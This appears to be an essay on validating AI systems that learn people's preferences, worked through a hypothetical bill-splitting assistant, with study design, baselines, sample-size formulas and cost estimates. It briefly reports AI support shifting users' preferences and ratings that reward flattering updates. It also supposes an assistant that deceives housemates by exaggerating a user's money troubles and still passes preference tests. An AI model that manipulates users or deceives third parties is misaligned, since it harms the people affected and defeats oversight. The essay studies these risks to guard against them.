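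Even a short conversation may change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers gave some participants the listener they had chosen and others the other one. After a five-minute chat, participants said which they would prefer in future. The researchers report that support from an AI shifted preferences even among people who had not chosen it. A company that recorded only people's later choices would mistake an effect of its product for a preference they already had. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users over 20 daily sessions, and found that the impact depended on both the strength of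 this behaviour and the length of exposure. According to Sharma and colleagues, that trial found no discernible long-term benefit to users' well-being.

### Missing users and missing outcomes

The emotional support experiment also found that AI support was better only for people who had chosen it. A company's records mostly cover these people, so estimates based on them will overstate how much everyone else would benefit. Users also decide whether to leave a rating. In the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, disempowerment potential became more common from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. This may reflect a change in the models, in which users left ratings, or both. For example, if better models make fewer basic mistakes, users will leave fewer ratings to complain about mistakes, and a larger share of the rated conversations will be personal.

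Developers rarely find out what happens after a conversation. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it there. Some immediate effects may also fade. In the Twitter study, users felt worse about their political opponents straight after reading posts chosen by the algorithm. But Milli and colleagues note that an experiment on Facebook and Instagram measured attitudes over up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps.

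A developer who followed up every conversation would still have to infer what people wanted. Someone may regret sending a message that Claude drafted only because the recipient reacted badly, even if the message conveyed exactly what the sender meant. A user who keeps asking an AI to make decisions may be losing confidence in their own judgment or, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, may prefer to defer. Even paid raters often change their scores when nothing has happened between ratings, so a thumbs-up followed by a complaint may be partly noise.

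## What an experiment would have to show before its results are trusted

No study described so far recorded people's choices, trained an AI system on those choices, and asked the same people months later what they thought of what the system had done for them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) makes the general case for testing alignment methods on people. If an AI system learns what people want by asking them questions, the result depends on how well they answer, and better machine learning cannot settle that. Irving and Askell describe human values roughly as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". On that definition, a study needs to continue after people make their choices, because they may revise them on reflection.

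### An assistant for people who share a home

Suppose a company wants to sell an assistant that divides shared costs among housemates. Ruth lives with two others. When a heating bill arrives or the landlord refunds some rent, her assistant proposes a split and negotiates it with them. It relies on a model fitted to choices she made in a survey before she started using it.

Egami and Hartman point out that no experiment is valid for every setting, so researchers need to name the target they want to generalise to.

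| Dimension | Target |
|---|---|
| People | Adults in Britain who rent with at least one person they are not related to |
| What differs between choices | The sum (£10 to £500), who caused the cost, and what each housemate earns |
| Outcome | The split the user stands by three months later |
| Context and period | Messages between housemates, during the year after the user takes the survey |

Reweighting can correct the mix of people in the study, but it cannot supply data on people missing from it, such as renters who live with strangers. The company should therefore decide in advance how many people it needs from each group. If too few people who live with strangers finish, the study has failed for that group, even if the overall results are good.

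### Which bills to test

Developers who test the assistant on a few bills of their own choosing will learn little about how it handles other bills. *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) argues that most behavioural experiments have a similar problem. Researchers vary one or two features and fix the others at more or less arbitrary values, so nobody can tell how similar two experiments are or combine their results. The paper proposes integrative experiments, in which researchers first define a design space and then sample experiments from it. The dimensions of this space are all the features of the situation and the participants that might matter.

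*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a long dispute about whether groups do better when members can pay to punish each other. The study varied 14 features of the game, such as the number of players (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and whether players could chat. The first wave covered 320 conditions, spread evenly over the design space, with about one group in each. The second wave used 20 new games drawn at random, each run 8 to 12 times with punishment and 8 to 12 times without. In total, 7,100 people took part.

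Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of players' money in the first wave, but its effect on group earnings was much less consistent. On a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes everything, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one second-wave game and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Researchers who each studied only one of these games would have reached opposite conclusions. The benefit of punishment in longer games also depended on whether players could chat. Models fitted to the first wave predicted the effects of punishment in new games better than laypeople or experts did, but they predicted group results, not individual choices.

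The assistant's developers could define their own family of situations in the same way. Its features might include the sum, the cause of the cost, the housemates' incomes, how long they have lived together, and whether they can see who proposed the split.

Two published commentaries question integrative design. Musslick and colleagues warn that it risks being "prematurely exploitative" in areas where researchers are still working out which kinds of experiment capture what they want to study. In *Representative design*, Holleman, Dhami and colleagues recommend sampling situations from the environment people live in, an older approach which they consider more realistic. Before defining the family, the developers can partly meet both criticisms by asking 200 households to keep a diary of shared costs for two months. The diaries will show which situations are common, and may contain disputes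 that nobody at the company had thought of, such as who pays for a guest's showers. Sampling evenly is still useful for situations that are rare but expensive, such as a flood.

The model fails this part of the study if it predicts well for situations like those in its training data but no better than a simple baseline for new situations drawn at random from the family. It also fails if it does worse than the baseline in any kind of situation that makes up, say, 5% or more of the diary entries, even if it beats the baseline on average.

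### The survey

Each participant makes 40 choices, then 40 more four weeks later. For each participant, the researchers fit one model to that person's first session and another to everyone else's first session, then use both to predict the person's second session. If people's own models do not predict their later choices better than the models of everyone else, the survey has captured no lasting differences between individuals. The company should then stop, or sell an assistant that treats all its users alike.

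Half the choices in each session are imaginary, and the researchers mark the other half as real. For one household in ten, they carry out one of the real choices with £60 of the study's money. Because each person faces both kinds, the researchers can test whether someone's imaginary choices predict their own real ones, which the experiments with mice and electric shocks could not do. They might count it as a failure if a model fitted only to imaginary choices is wrong about the real ones by more than £5 on average, though the exact limit matters less than setting it before anyone sees the data.

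The researchers also tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that their answers will train an AI assistant. In the ultimatum games described earlier, knowing this lowered acceptance of small offers by between 0.36 and 0.69 standard deviations. A study needs about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers tell participants about any AI involvement and, if they mislead anyone, get an ethics board's approval and explain afterwards. The researchers would therefore need approval to leave half the participants uninformed, and should let them withdraw their answers once they are told.

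A difference between the two groups would not by itself disqualify either set of answers. The assistant's users will all know that it learns from them, and some may be telling it how they want it to behave. The study fails on this point if the two groups' models propose clearly different splits and the follow-up cannot show which splits people stand by. The company would then have no good reason to prefer one model to the other.

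### Predictions before the bills arrive

After the second session, the researchers stop changing the model and deposit a copy in a public registry, so anyone can calculate what it would have predicted for a bill that arrived later. The plan for the whole study should already be in the registry. The trial guidelines recommend registering the plan before collecting any data, and stating in it a single main outcome, the ways the AI might fail and how the researchers would detect each failure. The researchers should also report every departure from the plan.

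For the next three months, the assistant makes no proposals. Participants settle their bills themselves, and before talking to their housemates they privately record the split they would suggest. Without that record, the researchers would see only the outcome of a negotiation, in which Ruth may have given way to a more stubborn housemate. If the assistant did make proposals, participants might accept them simply because they were offered. If the registered model predicts the private suggestions no better than the baselines do, it has failed. A model refitted to the new data is a different model and must be tested on new bills.

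### Use and later judgment

The assistant then starts making proposals for a randomly chosen two-thirds of the participants. The study includes only one person per household, since housemates affect each other's choices. For each bill, the software randomly uses the learned model, the average preferences of all participants, or a rule the user stated at the start. Users do not know which method produced a proposal and can reject any proposal.

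One week and three months after each large bill, the researchers show the user what everyone paid and two other splits, with an argument for each. They ask which split the user now endorses, and ask again on another day with the splits and arguments in a different order. The learned model fails if users endorse its proposals no more often than the others. It also fails if users like its proposals on the day of the bill but reject them three months later, for the same reason that approving ratings were a poor guide to the GPT-4o update.

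The remaining third continue without an assistant, as a comparison for anything that might change over the three months, including what people want. If Ruth and other users become less willing to pay for a poorer housemate and the comparison group does not, the assistant has probably influenced them. The trial guidelines recommend measuring harms such as lost skills and over-reliance in both groups, and treating a difference in dropout as a possible sign of harm. The researchers should also ask whether users still settle disputes in person and what their housemates think of the assistant, since the housemates did not choose it.

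The guidelines include a template for reporting a result. For example, a claim might be that among adults in Britain who rent with others, over three months of use, proposals from the learned model reduced the share of splits that users later rejected by six percentage points (95% interval 2 to 10), compared with proposals based on average preferences. The last part of the template is for cases where the result would need further evidence, such as sums above £500 in this example. A claim that does not fit the template usually goes further than the study allows. Parts of the guidelines need adapting because they were written for trials of how AI affects people's performance. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

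### Baselines and worst errors

The company needs to show that the learned model is better than simpler methods, such as splitting the money equally, using the average preferences of all participants, or asking each user. The table gives invented results for ten users dividing a £60 refund. Each error is the difference between the share a method proposed for the user and the share the user later stood by.

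| Method | Error for each of eight users | Error for each of the other two | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average preferences | £6 | £9 | £6.60 | £9 |
| Learned model | £2 | £20 | £5.60 | £20 |
| Rule the user stated when asked | £5 | £6 | £5.20 | £6 |

The learned model has a lower average error than the average preferences and is the best method for eight of the ten users, but for the other two it is wrong by a third of the refund. Asking has the lowest average error and is never wrong by more than £6. Reporting only the average errors of the first two methods would make the learned model look successful.

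The study should report the largest errors, whom they affected, and whether they usually went in the same direction. An assistant that consistently gives away the money of users who find it hard to say no is worse than one whose errors go in both directions, even if their errors are the same size on average.

People's answers depend on how the question is worded. Irving and Askell give the example of a trust game, where asking how much the second player *should* return can produce a different answer from asking how much most people *do* return. They also expect quick, direct questions to get quick judgments, and suggest that people may answer better after seeing an argument. The researchers should try several wordings in a pilot and use the best as the baseline. Otherwise the company could make its model look good by comparing it with answers to a badly worded question.

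Irving and Askell argue that if experiments show one method is reliably better than another, that result may be more likely to hold for future AI systems than a result showing that a particular method works.

### How many people

Researchers often choose a sample size that gives the study an 80% chance, or power, of detecting a correlation that really exists, while allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The usual approximation for the number of people is

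n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. The artanh function barely changes small correlations but stretches large ones. The average lab-field correlation in earlier research was 0.14, for which the formula gives (2.80/0.141)² + 3, or about 400 people. The correlation between the most realistic game in Barcelona and donations on the street was 0.65, for which it gives about 16.

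The trial guidelines recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims about AI. Although a correlation is not a causal claim, a company that adopted this level would need about 673 people to detect a correlation of 0.14. According to the same guidelines, detecting a difference between subgroups, such as whether the model works less well for people on low incomes, takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect. With 700 participants, subgroup comparisons could suggest what to study next but could not establish much.

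### Why a detectable correlation is not enough

A study with 400 people can show that a game predicts behaviour better than chance while the game remains nearly useless for acting on anyone's behalf. Suppose the share of a £60 refund that people want follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of £10. If the assistant knows only the average, its errors also have a standard deviation of £10. If it uses a measure that correlates at r with what people want, the standard deviation of its errors becomes

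£10 × √(1 − r²)

| Correlation | People needed to detect it (5% level) | Standard deviation of the errors | Predictions within £5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average only) | | £10.00 | 38% |
| 0.14 | 398 | £9.90 | 39% |
| 0.21 | 176 | £9.78 | 39% |
| 0.65 | 16 | £7.60 | 49% |

A correlation of 0.14 reduces the typical prediction error by 1%, from £10 to £9.90. Recruiting more people makes the estimate of the correlation more precise but does not improve the predictions. Even a correlation of 0.65, which is very high for this kind of research, leaves half of the predictions wrong by more than £5. The correlation would have to be about 0.95 for nine in ten predictions to fall within £5 of the true value.

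Part of the error may come from Ruth's own inconsistency, and the researchers can reduce this part by comparing predictions with her average over several similar bills. But they should not assume that the remaining errors are noise, since the two users with £20 errors in the earlier table may have consistent preferences that the model predicts incorrectly.

A small study also gives a poor estimate of how strong a link is. With 16 people, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.87, and at the lower end the measure would predict hardly better than guessing the average for everyone. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on either side takes roughly 130 people.

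### Cost

Two sessions at £10 each would cost £14,000 for 700 people. Giving one household in ten £60 to divide would add £4,200, and the diaries would add perhaps £4,000. Paying each person £40 for recording bills and answering follow-up questions would add another £28,000. The total is about £50,000 before salaries, which is affordable for a company with thousands of customers but not for many university teams. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a far more capable AI system might require thousands to tens of thousands of people and up to tens of millions of short interactions.

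Dropping steps to save money is risky because, according to the trial guidelines, strength in one part of a study does not make up for a gap in another. Stopping early is safer. The two survey sessions cost much less than the months of bills, and a model that cannot predict people's answers four weeks later is not worth testing in the field. Irving and Askell add that an early failure is valuable because it leaves time to try another method. They also think a negative result may be easier to believe than a positive one, since they expect alignment to become harder as AI systems improve.

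The assistant may also be out of date by the time the study ends. The researchers can still test a new model against the participants' choices and later judgments, as long as its developers have not seen that data. This works because people change more slowly than software, though each reuse of the data makes it easier for developers to tailor a model to it.

### No independent measure of what people want

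A more basic objection is that the study never observes Ruth's true preferences. It compares the model's proposals with her choices and later judgments, and both could be wrong. Irving and Askell face the same difficulty with debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which was more truthful and useful. They want to use debate for questions that nobody can answer independently, so nobody could check whether it had worked.

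They propose starting with questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. The assistant's researchers could similarly assign people goals, for example by paying some participants a bonus for making the poorest housemate as well off as possible and others for keeping every payment equal. Analysts who don't know the goals would then try to infer them from the participants' choices. Unlike the simulated players in earlier tests, these participants would make human mistakes. Success would still be weaker evidence than failure, because people may pursue an assigned goal more single-mindedly than their own.

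Researchers can also check the parts of an answer that are not in dispute. Irving and Askell describe an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers under names that sounded either white or African American. The name affected how often employers replied. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people agree that the name should not have mattered. Similarly, the assistant's proposed split should not depend on the order in which Ruth lists her housemates, or on whether the app shows the refund as £60 or as three payments of £20. If it does, the researchers have found an error without knowing what Ruth wants.

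Neither check avoids the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Treating Ruth's reflective judgment as better than her first choice is a normative assumption, and no amount of data on her behaviour can confirm it. But the study states the assumption openly, so people who reject it can propose a different outcome. The researchers should still expect to wrongly accept methods more often than they wrongly reject them. Irving and Askell's main worry about their own experiments is that a method will pass the tests and then fail in use, which is a reason to set strict limits.

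### Assistants that ask before acting

An assistant does not need to predict every choice if it can ask Ruth when it is unsure. Suppose interrupting her is as bad for her as losing 50p. If the assistant has a 20% chance of misjudging a small bill, and a mistake would cost her £1, acting alone has an expected cost of 20p, so it should act without asking. If it has the same chance of misjudging a refund, and a mistake would cost her £40, the expected cost is £8, so it should ask.

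Irving and Askell argue that AI systems usually have a safe fallback, which is to do nothing until people have thought further, although they acknowledge exceptions such as a car whose brakes have failed. Developers can also decide that an AI system will not answer certain kinds of question that people answer unreliably. Developers have more freedom than most social scientists, who want to understand how people behave in everyday life and cannot rearrange it. For instance, a developer can train people to give better answers or change the situation in which they answer.

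This objection does lower the accuracy the assistant needs, but it adds two other requirements. The first is that the assistant's confidence must match how often it is right. If it gives a 95% chance that users will approve a split, and they approve only 85% of such splits, it will act alone when it should have asked. The researchers can check this with the bills from the silent period, and should treat a large gap between predicted and actual approval rates as a failure even if the average error is small.

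The experiment must also show that users consider a proposal before approving it. Someone who receives a request for approval every few days may soon tap "yes" without reading. To check this, the researchers could sometimes show two options in random order without revealing which one the assistant favours. If users choose the assistant's option about half the time when it is unmarked but approve it 95% of the time when the assistant recommends it, their approval is not much of a safeguard.

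### Whether preferences are the right target

A bad assistant could pass even a perfectly run study. Suppose Ruth would happily let an assistant exaggerate her money troubles to lower her share of the rent, and would still endorse this three months later. An assistant that learned to do this would pass every test of how accurately it had inferred her preferences.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that matching preferences is the wrong goal for AI systems in general. It holds that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and may have no settled way of trading some values against others. It adds that preferences change over time and between contexts, so they cannot serve as a fixed target for an AI system with a broad range of tasks. The paper proposes that developers align each system with standards suited to its role, such as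 those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate them. For the housemates' assistant, a standard might be that it never makes false statements or hides how it arrived at a split.

The argument applies more strongly to a general assistant than to this one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that developers can learn reward functions from people for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other, and dividing a heating bill is usually such a task. But Ruth may refuse to put a monetary value on staying friends with her housemates. If the survey forces her to choose, the model will include such a value anyway, so the survey should let her answer that she cannot compare two options. The assistant should ask her about those cases instead of calculating an answer.

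A company that uses role-based standards still needs evidence from realistic settings. An honest assistant has to know which honest proposal Ruth wants. If the company surveys renters about what a good assistant would do, their answers raise the same doubts as answers about money. People who agree in a survey that everyone should pay according to income may object when the first bill arrives. The company can test agreed standards as it tests inferred preferences, by asking users and housemates after several months whether they still accept them.

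### Different standards for different stakes

The amount of this evidence required should increase with the size of the possible loss, how hard the loss is to reverse, and how much of it falls on people who never agreed to use the assistant. An assistant that chooses between two polite wordings of a reminder needs hardly any of this evidence.

| Decision | If the assistant is wrong | What its developer should show first |
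|---|---|---|
| Splitting a £15 broadband bill | Ruth corrects it next month | It beats an equal split on average, and users can easily undo its choices |
| Dividing a £400 refund | Somebody loses money, and the housemates may fall out | It passes the full study, rarely makes a large error, and asks before agreeing |
| Investing a pension | The loss may not show for decades | It infers preferences from repeated, realistic choices, and acts only with informed approval |
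| Allocating a kidney | A patient may die | Inferred preferences are not enough; the exchange needs a rule that people have openly agreed on |

Ruling out serious errors also takes more people when the stakes are higher. If a model makes no serious error for any of 300 randomly chosen users, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of users would experience one. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 users with no serious errors. The study of 700 people could therefore support a claim about refunds, where an error in one case in 200 is tolerable, but not the same claim about pensions, where the provider also could not observe the outcome within a few months.

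An adviser who misjudges 1% of clients may harm a handful of people, but a model with the same error rate would misjudge 10,000 of a million households, and the errors may all fall on people with similar circumstances. The company should therefore start with small bills and a limited number of households, and raise these limits only as users' later judgments come in.
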